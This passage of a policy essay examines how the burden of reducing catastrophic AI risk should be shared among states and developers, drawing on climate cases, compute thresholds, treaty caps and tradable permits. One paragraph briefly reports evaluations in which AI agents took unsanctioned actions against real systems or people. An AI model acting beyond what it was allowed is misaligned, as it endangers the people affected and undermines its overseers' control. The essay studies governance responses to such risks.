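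The argument needs changing for AI, where extinction is part of the problem from the start. Under the 1 per cent ceiling imagined earlier, a risk of up to 1 per cent a year would remain even if everyone complied. If some actors do not comply, the risk grows, and the others may be unable to bring it back down. If one of the ten developers sharing that ceiling ran a risk of 1 per cent instead of its 0.1 per cent, the total would be about 1.9 per cent, and it would still be 1 per cent if the other nine stopped altogether. If the careless developer ran a risk of 2 per cent, the total would exceed the ceiling whatever the others did to their own systems. Careful developers can therefore compensate only so far by reducing their own risk, and the remaining duty is to stop the careless one.

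McLaughlin's argument applies more directly to other questions about fairness in AI, such as whether late entrants should have a chance to build their own frontier models. Their case for that chance is strongest when the total risk is under control. If the leaders have already exceeded a safe total, another developer would add to the excess. The late entrants would then have to wait because of the leaders' failure, which is unfair to them and strengthens their claim to guaranteed access to existing models.

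McLaughlin considers three ways to bring extinction into climate justice: as the loss of something valuable in humanity itself, as a threat to people's sense that their lives have meaning, and as a reason for stronger forms of protest. The last seems most promising to McLaughlin. Some writers argue that the scale of the danger permits protest that goes beyond peaceful, public lawbreaking, such as sabotaging property without hurting anyone. McLaughlin doesn't decide which acts are justified and warns that talk of an emergency can seem to justify almost anything. The warning applies even more to AI. States' climate pledges fall short of a temperature limit they agreed on, but no comparable limit on total AI risk exists. Estimates of the danger also vary so widely that protesters and governments could honestly disagree about whether there is an emergency.

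### When a partial effort achieves nothing

In the pond case, each extra rescue saves a child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases in which all ten adults must act together to save even one child. Some AI problems resemble these cases. For example, a pause in training may achieve little if one leading developer ignores it, for the weakest-link reasons discussed earlier.

Finley describes a poisoned person who needs an antidote made of two ingredients, one held by Smith and the other by Jones. If Smith refuses to hand over the first while Jones hurries to help and pleads with Smith, the person dies and only Smith is responsible. If neither is willing to help, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the victim alone. Robert Goodin likewise argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) that other people's unwillingness excuses someone who would have played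 their part, but that people who are all unwilling cannot use one another's unwillingness as an excuse.

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, explains what such willingness requires. Suppose Caligula's bodyguards could safely remove him if they acted together, but would be caught if they discussed it. A guard who starts alone will probably die for nothing, so no guard has a duty to start. But a guard who would stay out even if the others were ready has failed in a duty. Aas concludes that each member of such a group must either do their part, or be reasonably uncertain that the others will act and be prepared to act if that changes. A minister who has never asked whether other countries would join does not meet this condition just because they have not joined.

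A conditional pledge lets a small country be ready to contribute without wasting money. Suppose an extra $4 billion from the minister's country would do $10 billion worth of good if the leading powers kept an agreement, and none if they broke it. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance they keep it. Paying now costs $4 billion for an expected benefit of $2 billion. If the country instead promises to pay once the leading powers have shown that they are complying, it pays nothing if they don't comply, and the expected net benefit is 20 per cent of $6 billion, or $1.2 billion.

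Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two countries each say "we will if you will", both may be sincere and still neither may act. Aas recognises that members' readiness is not enough if they cannot turn it into joint action. Someone has to propose a date, a list of the countries that must join, and a way to check what each has done. Similarly, a company's commitment that depends on its competitors is a form of readiness only if outsiders can tell when the conditions have been met and the company then acts.

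In these cases the small actor's main duty is to build an agreement. Kahn had already proposed a similar "collectivization duty" for people who contribute to a harm. Partial compliance is a reason to extend it to people who don't contribute, because their help may work only through an agreement. A country could also move some of its money from an effort that is sure to fail to one that does not depend on the leaders, such as stockpiling vaccines.

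### Doing less because others do less

Aas gives the example of a towing company whose owner has not provided anywhere to put the cars, so the driver does not have to hitch one up. Sometimes doing one's original part can even do harm. Kugelberg and Stemplowska borrow an example from the philosopher David Estlund of a patient who needs pill A for pain and pill B to counter the severe nausea that A causes. Without B, taking A may leave the patient worse off. Similarly, a plan might require every country to share its tests of dangerous models and protect the results from theft. If several countries stopped protecting the results, the others might have to stop sharing their tests.

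These examples excuse an actor from a particular task that has become pointless or harmful, but they don't permit doing less in general. Most safety spending does some good even if others spend nothing. It may then do more good per dollar, since the first projects a fund pays for are usually the most valuable. If so, the American withdrawal would make the country's $6 billion more useful. The exception is a withdrawal that makes the remaining spending so much less effective that it fails Charles Jones's test for spending anything at all. A defecting leader could conceivably do this to some programmes.

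The minister might also ask what right a great power has to press small countries to do their duties when it ignores its own. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss the same problem in the case of states that refuse refugees and then force other states to admit them. It is doubtful that such states have the right to use force, but the states they press still have duties to the refugees. Likewise, a small country could reasonably reject American threats because of American hypocrisy, but that hypocrisy would be a poor reason to leave people in other countries less safe.

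### How much a small actor can be asked to pay

Even defenders of slack-taking think the duty has limits. Singer's strong principle requires people to give until giving more would leave them worse off than those they help, and his weaker version requires them to give only until they would have to sacrifice something morally important. Finley argues only that people must take up some slack and leaves the amount open. Keith Horton, whom Finley cites, thinks the complaint of unfairness grows with the slack and can eventually outweigh the duty. Collins answers the objection that slack-taking demands too much by pointing out that keeping a promise or saving a child can also demand too much, and nobody concludes that there are no such duties. Other people's wrongs also create many ordinary duties, such as the duty to help someone who has been attacked.

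For the minister's country, the higher bill of $10 billion comes to about $1,000 a person, out of an average income of $60,000. That is a real sacrifice, but it is hard to call excessive if the spending would noticeably lower the chance of mass death. In India, the same share of income, 1.67 per cent, would be about $50 out of an average of $3,000, and some of it would come from people who cannot meet their basic needs. With an exemption for basic needs, India would pay nothing and the European Union would pay about $447 billion, more than 2 per cent of its GDP. The richer parties would then have the stronger claim to be reaching their limit.

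If the other three also refused, the country could not fill the gap, because the whole $770 billion is more than its GDP. Its extra $4 billion covers little more than 1 per cent of what the United States left unpaid. The country could probably do more by helping to bring the United States back. If $50 million of diplomacy raised the chance of that by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $3.1 billion a year. Nobody knows whether diplomacy would have that much effect, but with a tenth of the effect, the expected gain would still be several times the cost.

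## What states with little frontier compute owe

Two European courts have rejected governments' defence that their own emissions were too small to matter to climate change, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice set out climate duties that apply to all states. A minister may make a similar argument about AI, accepting that diplomacy could work but denying that a country with one per cent of the world's AI compute has a duty to attempt it.

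### The small-share defence in court

In *Urgenda v Netherlands*, the environmental foundation Urgenda sued to make the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government argued that Dutch emissions were minimal, that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperatures and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. It lost in all three courts, most recently in the Supreme Court in 2019.

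The Supreme Court started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and to private and family life. Both rights oblige a state to take suitable measures against a "real and immediate risk" to its residents. A risk is immediate in this sense if it threatens those people directly, even if the harm is decades away. The court held that this obligation covers a danger that every country helps to cause, and that each country must do "its part".

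The court drew one reason from the UN climate convention of 1992, which gives all countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", a shared duty that varies with each country's contribution and capacity. General international law also forbids states to harm one another, and when several states pollute the same river, each answers for its own discharge. The court also argued that a state could easily escape its responsibility if it could point to its small share or to other countries' failures, and that ruling out those excuses gives the best chance that every country contributes. It added that every cut leaves more room in the remaining carbon budget, so "no reduction is negligible".

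The Dutch government made an argument like the minister's about the data centre across the border. It said companies might move production to countries with looser rules, and that Dutch cuts under the EU's emissions trading system would let other members emit more. The Court of Appeal found that the government had not shown companies would move, and it refused to assume that other members would do less. The minister would likewise need evidence about data centres.

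In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland pointed to its small proportion of global emissions and its limited capacity to change the climate alone. The court answered that each state has its own share of responsibilities, which depends on its own capabilities and not on what other states do. It responded to the "drop in the ocean" argument by holding that nobody has to prove the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. It is enough that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

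A small country's emissions cuts cannot alter the outcome of climate change, so at most they have a real prospect of mitigating the harm very slightly. The court admitted that the causal link is weaker here than with local pollution. Stoyanova (2024) argues that the causal links the judges described ultimately mattered little to their finding that Switzerland had breached the Convention. A court could easily reach the opposite result for AI. If a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, a judge might say it has no real prospect of changing anything, although it would save 82,000 lives in expectation.

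The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, explains that states owe the international community as a whole a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm across borders. Customary law binds states without a treaty because they generally follow its rules as law. The court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The duties also include regulating private actors, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes, so a government could not defend itself by saying that companies do the polluting.

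### What carries over to AI

The two European rulings rely heavily on the climate convention, and no comparable treaty assigns states a share of responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. The only binding international treaty on AI is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found nothing in that treaty's text about loss of control or about help with weapons of mass destruction.

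The judges could also rely on the findings of the UN's climate science panel, which neither government challenged. The Dutch court could use a target of 25 to 40 per cent emissions cuts for wealthy countries as a group, which the panel had linked to a limit on warming. For AI, there is no agreed estimate of the danger and no numerical target, so a judge could more easily find that a state had done nothing at all than that it had done too little.

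The customary duty in the International Court's opinion does not depend on a climate treaty, so it is the best candidate for a duty that covers AI. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report the court's view that climate harms can be clearly linked to major emitters, and that people who suffer them may be entitled to reparations. No AI catastrophe has happened, however, so there is no comparable harm to trace. A duty of prevention applies before harm occurs, but a court enforcing it would still need to know which precautions a careful state would take.

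The Dutch court's practical argument was that if a share of one per cent excused a country from acting, it would excuse most of the world. This argument doesn't depend on a treaty or a unit of measurement, so it applies just as well to an agreement on testing models as to one on emissions. The claim that no reduction is negligible applies less well, because every tonne of carbon adds some warming, while a data centre that only recommends videos may add no risk of catastrophe.

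### The claim that states must already regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue from four premises that states have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without a treaty on it.

1. There is a chance, of unknown size but greater than zero, that AI will cause human extinction.
2. The precautionary principle tells states not to put off preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.
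3. This is a general principle of international law, so it binds states without an AI treaty.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people against threats to their lives, and precaution extends this to uncertain threats.

It follows that states must regulate the development of AI.

Few people would deny the first premise, but it supports little by itself. Almost any powerful technology has some chance of ending in disaster, and a duty to regulate all of them would have no limit. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights required evidence that the risk met a certain threshold. Druzin and colleagues offer evidence of more than a bare possibility, such as a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But they accept that there is no scientific consensus on the risk.

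Lawyers are more likely to attack the third premise. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's exact legal scope and content are still disputed. States wrote precaution into the climate convention, so the Dutch and European judges did not have to decide whether it would bind states on its own. A court hearing an AI case would have to decide that question.

The *Urgenda* ruling supports the fourth premise. The Dutch Supreme Court read the right to life together with the precautionary principle and held that a state must take preventive measures even when it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise. But the Dutch government agreed that climate change was dangerous and that emissions had to fall. With AI, a government could dispute that the danger exists. It could also argue from the same principle that slowing AI risks the irreversible loss of cures that AI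 would have found.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a state must do something, not whether the minister's country owes $6 billion or a short statute on testing. Human rights duties are also owed mainly to people within a state's own territory, so the argument supports rules for the country's own data centres and market more strongly than it supports payments for research abroad.

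### Whether middle powers can change anything

A state can hardly owe an effort that is sure to fail. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers' attempts to govern frontier development in the United States and China are sure to fail. His first example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. If a rule became burdensome, he expects American developers would enlist their government against it. He thinks UN "red lines" would fail too, because the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. In his view, foreign rules used to work best when officials could introduce them quietly, and AI is now too prominent for that.

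Leicht also thinks the attempts do damage. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and at home a government that spends its bargaining power on a global mission seems to neglect its own citizens. He praises the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI for describing honestly what it would take to force the great powers to stop. By his account, their plan has middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, with no way to back out and a large reward for any country that defects.

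He wants middle powers to pursue their national interest instead, partly because this would also make the world safer. Criminals may target rich countries that are slow to build defences, so these countries have an interest in better ones. A middle power has fewer ways to protect its workers if income moves to American AI companies, since it cannot easily tax them and redistribute the proceeds. A middle power that grew strong this way might also gain some influence over AI development later.

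Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) argues for joint action. It was published after Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations. Most governments had no access. Chatham House describes two options for them. They can align with the United States or China in exchange for technology, but this does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Or they can coordinate by sharing information about threats, setting up joint response teams and bargaining with AI companies as a bloc. The companies have reason to listen because they need customers' trust and would suffer from a general disruption.

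The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chatham House accepts that middle powers will not break the two superpowers' dominance, and most of its proposals would help countries withstand attacks, which Leicht also wants. The EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos after talks with Anthropic. This is evidence that a large market can bargain for information, but it does not show that the EU could make Anthropic delay a model.

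These arguments do not settle how much a country should do for people elsewhere. If every country follows its national interest, the free-rider problem remains for defences that protect everyone, such as repairs to software that the whole world uses. Leicht's argument gives the minister a reason to choose effective measures over symbolic ones, but it does not justify doing nothing.

### What a state can offer without much compute

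The countries with the strongest leverage are those that host bottlenecks in chip production, such as the Netherlands for lithography machines, Taiwan for chips and South Korea for high-bandwidth memory. A supplier could attach conditions to its sales, for instance by licensing machines only to chipmakers that keep records of who buys their most advanced chips. Leicht agrees that such countries have real leverage but calls using it economically suicidal. That describes a full cut-off, whereas conditions would cost far less in lost sales, and a buyer might accept them to keep its supply.

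Governments of large markets can set rules for models built elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the European duties but not the Korean ones.

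Schwab and colleagues report a dispute about how much such rules affect other countries. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and the European standard would spread abroad. Christoph could be right about a duty to publish a risk assessment, which a company can meet without changing its model, and Iradukunda about a duty to remove a dangerous ability, which changes the model for everyone who uses it.

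Governments also buy AI, and Japan's 2026 procurement guideline specifies the evidence that a supplier of generative AI has to provide. The guideline has no legal force, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

Testing takes much less compute than training a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos on simulated cyberattacks and published its findings in April 2026. In July it reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Other governments could use these findings without repeating the tests. But this work depends on the companies' cooperation, and outside evaluators say access is inconsistent and they get days instead of weeks to test.

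Countries that host data centres can bargain before construction starts. OpenAI's programme for partner countries has offered benefits such as nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates, according to Chatham House. A host government that can obtain such benefits could also ask for security inspections or advance notice of large training runs. Its bargaining position is stronger if its neighbours set the same conditions.

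Small states have often been useful in diplomacy because neither side in a dispute fears them. Chatham House proposes Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as hosts for emergency channels between governments in an AI crisis. Kenya, which has very little frontier compute, belongs with Japan, the EU and others to an international network that shares information about AI risks. Chatham House wants governments to strengthen the network because it was not built for political action.

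### What twenty jurisdictions have done so far

Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. They read the original legal texts up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. They recorded what each provision requires, of whom and with what legal force. They also noted where a full search found nothing, and had experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

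| Area | What the jurisdictions have | How far it binds developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 of 20 | Binding law reaches them in the EU and South Korea |
| Testing and verification | Provisions in 16 of 20 | No binding duty outside the EU |
| Prohibitions | 127, of which 90 target uses and 24 target capabilities | About a fifth of the capability bans are binding |
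| Reporting serious incidents | Duties of their own in 10 of 20 | No binding duty in force outside the EU |

Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Bans on uses work only after someone has misused a system, whereas a dangerous capability can be tested for before release. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules.

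The survey partly supports Leicht, since most of these governments already regulate the use of AI but not its development. It also shows how much they could do without waiting for the United States or China. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a safety institute or something similar, but of these bodies only the EU's AI Office can act on test results. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the mandates that governments gave the other bodies, although they did not record whether those bodies have the staff or budget to do more.

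The study is limited as evidence about what states owe. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty for their range and do not claim that they represent all middle powers. They coded what the texts require, not what officials or companies do, and the Japanese example shows that the two can differ. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted some of the most demanding bills but had passed none of them when the survey closed. So low income has not stopped governments from proposing strict rules, but the survey cannot show whether they could enforce them.

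### Whether the power to help creates a duty

The supplier countries already play a large part in causing the risk, so Switzerland is a clearer test case. Suppose it causes almost none of the danger but could host a channel through which two great powers settle an AI emergency. Its causal share gives it no reason to host, but refusing would seem wrong if hosting were a small burden and nobody else could do it as well. Caney's example of the sick dinner guest prompts the same intuition.

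Courts have taken a similar view. The European Court of Human Rights tied each state's duty to its own capabilities, and the Dutch court said that past emissions could not be the only basis for dividing the work. Both cases involved countries that did emit, so neither ruling shows that a state that did not contribute to the problem has a duty. The ability-to-pay principle does support such a duty, but it is based on wealth, and states can have other means of helping. A small country that supplies something AI developers need may have more leverage over AI than a much richer country that does not.

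One objection is that this penalises countries for having built useful industries. The Netherlands did not develop its lithography industry to police AI, and it would lose sales while other countries benefited from its restraint. But other countries could cover the cost. Suppose a licence condition cost a supplier country $5 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of a GDP of $1 trillion. If the five parties in the earlier example compensated it, they would pay about 0.006 per cent of their combined GDP. The supplier would have a strong claim to that money, and without it could reasonably refuse the more expensive measures.

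A second objection is that leverage can make things worse. Leicht warns that threatened middle powers might try to halt AI development, and that the shock could be destabilising at a dangerous time. This risk limits how a state may use its leverage. Sabotaging another country's digital infrastructure would also violate the rule against harming other states, on which the Dutch court relied. A duty to help can require a state to set conditions, share test results or offer a meeting place without requiring it to threaten anyone.

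Power is also spread among so many states and companies that each can wait for another to use it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries which kinds of actors bear the most responsibility. They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks and seven kinds of actors, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about.

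Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The single category of governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 to 5 for most risks. Users and members of the public received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low ratings, even though the chip supplier had a large Shapley value in the earlier example.

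The ratings do not show whether power alone creates a duty, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence. A regulator could score 5 because it ought to act, because it is able to, or because its failure would let the harm happen. The study also did not distinguish between countries' governments, so the same high rating covers the United States and Peru. About 79 per cent of the participants came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues.

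One expert wrote that governance bodies have to broker the relationship between developers and the people affected until developers' incentives match the public interest. This reason for giving governments a large role applies in small countries too. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many actors share a responsibility, none of them may take it on. They recommend that developers and governments keep primary responsibility and that other actors add further layers of protection.

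The minister's country has no essential supplier and a market of only 10 million people, so it can help only modestly. It can still require tests in its own data centres, buy AI on the same terms as its neighbours and give a testing institute the power to act on its results. An institute costing $60 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of the country's GDP, a hundredth of the $6 billion in the earlier example. The minister may have good grounds to dispute the $6 billion, but those grounds would not justify refusing to spend $60 million.

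## Rules and proposals that divide the burden

The minister's country can fund a testing institute by itself, but other governments have already written most of the rules that its AI companies will face abroad. The rules in force set a size threshold and put nearly all the duties on developers above it. None of them divides a total risk among developers.

### Exemptions by size

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer above this threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk, so a small developer with an unusually dangerous model may still be covered.

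Companies that modify other developers' models have a separate exemption. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than that.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, including some to leading developers about safety and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The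 July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties fall only on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Smaller developers have to publish basic information about the model, according to Lawfare, but are exempt from most of the reporting.

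Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while California would require little more than a description of it. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford lawyers and auditors but a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can publish a model's weights as easily as a rich company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports another worry, that obligations increase sharply at the law's limits. A company might stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations or arrange its business to keep its revenue under $500 million.

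California's approach is spreading. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no statute overriding state AI laws.

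In November 2026 a panel appointed by California's governor proposed going much further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists mandatory independent audits, emergency shutdown powers and a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge would fund a public computing service, so the largest developers would pay for other people's access to compute. These are still recommendations, and the legislature returns on 7 December, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

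### When exempt developers add up

These exemptions benefit small developers, and may benefit the public too if the exempt models are harmless. Whether they are harmless overall depends on how many there are as well as how dangerous each one is. Suppose ten covered developers each run a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, as in the earlier calculation, and each exempt model adds a hundredth of that. Three hundred exempt models would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the covered developers' 1 per cent, and a thousand could double it. Three hundred is plausible, since in July 2025 The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and another 126 that might have been.

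A fixed compute limit becomes outdated in two ways. Companies spend more on training each year, so ordinary models pass the limit. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months and reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, to which the Commission had not committed. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the models below any limit become more dangerous, and raising the limit would exempt more of them. If the compute needed for some harmful ability fell tenfold, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could do what once took 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 would not cover it. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, which helps only if the reviewers look at what exempt models can do as well as how many models it covers.

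Exempt devices could also provide enough computing power to train a frontier model if someone linked enough of them together. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could do that secretly today, so exempting phones is safe for now. Larsen and colleagues warn that this could change if production of consumer devices roughly doubled.

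### The same cap for everyone

Other proposals would forbid anyone from carrying out training runs above a fixed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) drafts a treaty that would postpone AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin, and would also stop research that made the cap less effective.

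Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare this cap with those proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column below is a separate calculation. It assumes 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training never quite reaches that speed.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
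|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | about 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | not specified | about 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 3 years |

Ten thousand H100s matter because that is roughly the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which stand out on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could control the chips they know about, but that finding hidden ones is the first task to become impossible as the cap falls. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

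The strictest cap is the easiest to break in secret. A hidden site of 1,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need over 30 years to reach 10²⁷. To catch such sites, the draft treaty would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Many universities and small companies own clusters of that size, so a rule aimed at a few giant developers would also subject thousands of small actors to inspection.

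All four proposals set the same limit in every country on the size of a single run or site, rather than giving each country a share of a total. The leaders would lose the most, as under any uniform ceiling, and the total risk would still depend on how many developers worked just below the limit.

The minister could not stay out of this treaty without consequences, since its members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and would restrict their access to foreign cloud computing. A country with some data centres and no chip factories would lose far more by staying out than by accepting inspections. Members can easily withhold chips from countries that don't join, even though nobody can exclude those countries from the safety the treaty provides.

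Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the plan. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses the same regime, argues that running existing models could remain legal because they are not catastrophically dangerous, but that once someone had built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it.

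### Permits that companies can trade

A cap on total compute would come closer to a shared budget. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes that a regulator cap the compute developers may use for high-stakes training in a given period and require them to obtain tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk weight, and a developer with poor safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of training.

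Suppose the regulator issues 120 permits, each covering 10²⁵ operations at a weight of 1. A large developer with good safeguards has a weight of 1 and plans a run of 10²⁷ operations, so it needs 100 permits. A small developer plans a run one fifth as large, but it protects its models badly and has a weight of 2.5, so it needs 50. Together they need 150, 30 more than exist. If the small developer improved its safeguards enough to lower its weight to 1, it would need only 20, and both runs would fit under the cap. At $2 million a permit, it would save $60 million, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on better safeguards.

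The scheme limits risk only if the weights are right. If the evaluators wrongly gave the small developer a weight of 1, it would buy 20 permits for a run that should require 50, and the regulator would record a total of 120 instead of the true 150. The scheme also treats risk as proportional to compute, so ten runs of 10²⁶ operations need as many permits as one run of 10²⁷, although the single large model may be much more dangerous. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not harm and that developers might split their training to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs.

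Small developers pay only for what they use, but they would have to outbid much richer companies when permits were scarce. The permits go to developers, not states, and Christoph does not say how countries would divide the cap. Christoph would auction the permits and spend some of the revenue on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. In the example, the auction would raise $240 million, enough to run four institutes like the one the minister's country could afford.

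*Plan A* gives countries their own caps. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, then pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it. Members would limit growth in the production of robots and AI chips to fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, puts the American cap in 2032 at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. That is about 250 times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the world total, so the cap would slow growth but fall far short of freezing it.

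*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a plan in which governments would sell the permits to the highest bidder, let buyers trade them freely and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". A permit would cost around $200,000 per robot. If all 80 million American robots needed a permit at that price, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. National caps would then divide this income among countries as well as permission to build. If every country's cap grew at the same rate from its current production, each would keep its present share of both, and a country that makes no chips or robots would have no permits to sell.

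The reviewer on LessWrong expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious split that the parties would converge on. Even if the two leaders settled a deal, it might not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* names covert projects and the breakdown of the deal as the main dangers, and considers a breakdown the larger one. Another post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, notes that the plan largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory will find a way to build superintelligent AI without huge amounts of compute. The post mostly agrees, because about 90 per cent of progress in methods seems to need large-scale computing, but treats the point as an important crux. If the plan is wrong about this, chip permits would do little to control the most dangerous small actor.

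### Paying for one another's accidents

Permits charge developers before anything goes wrong, whereas Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes charging them afterwards. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. At present, a company pays damages only up to the value of what it owns, and the victims bear the remaining losses. Friedman models the scheme on the American funds through which insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt rival.

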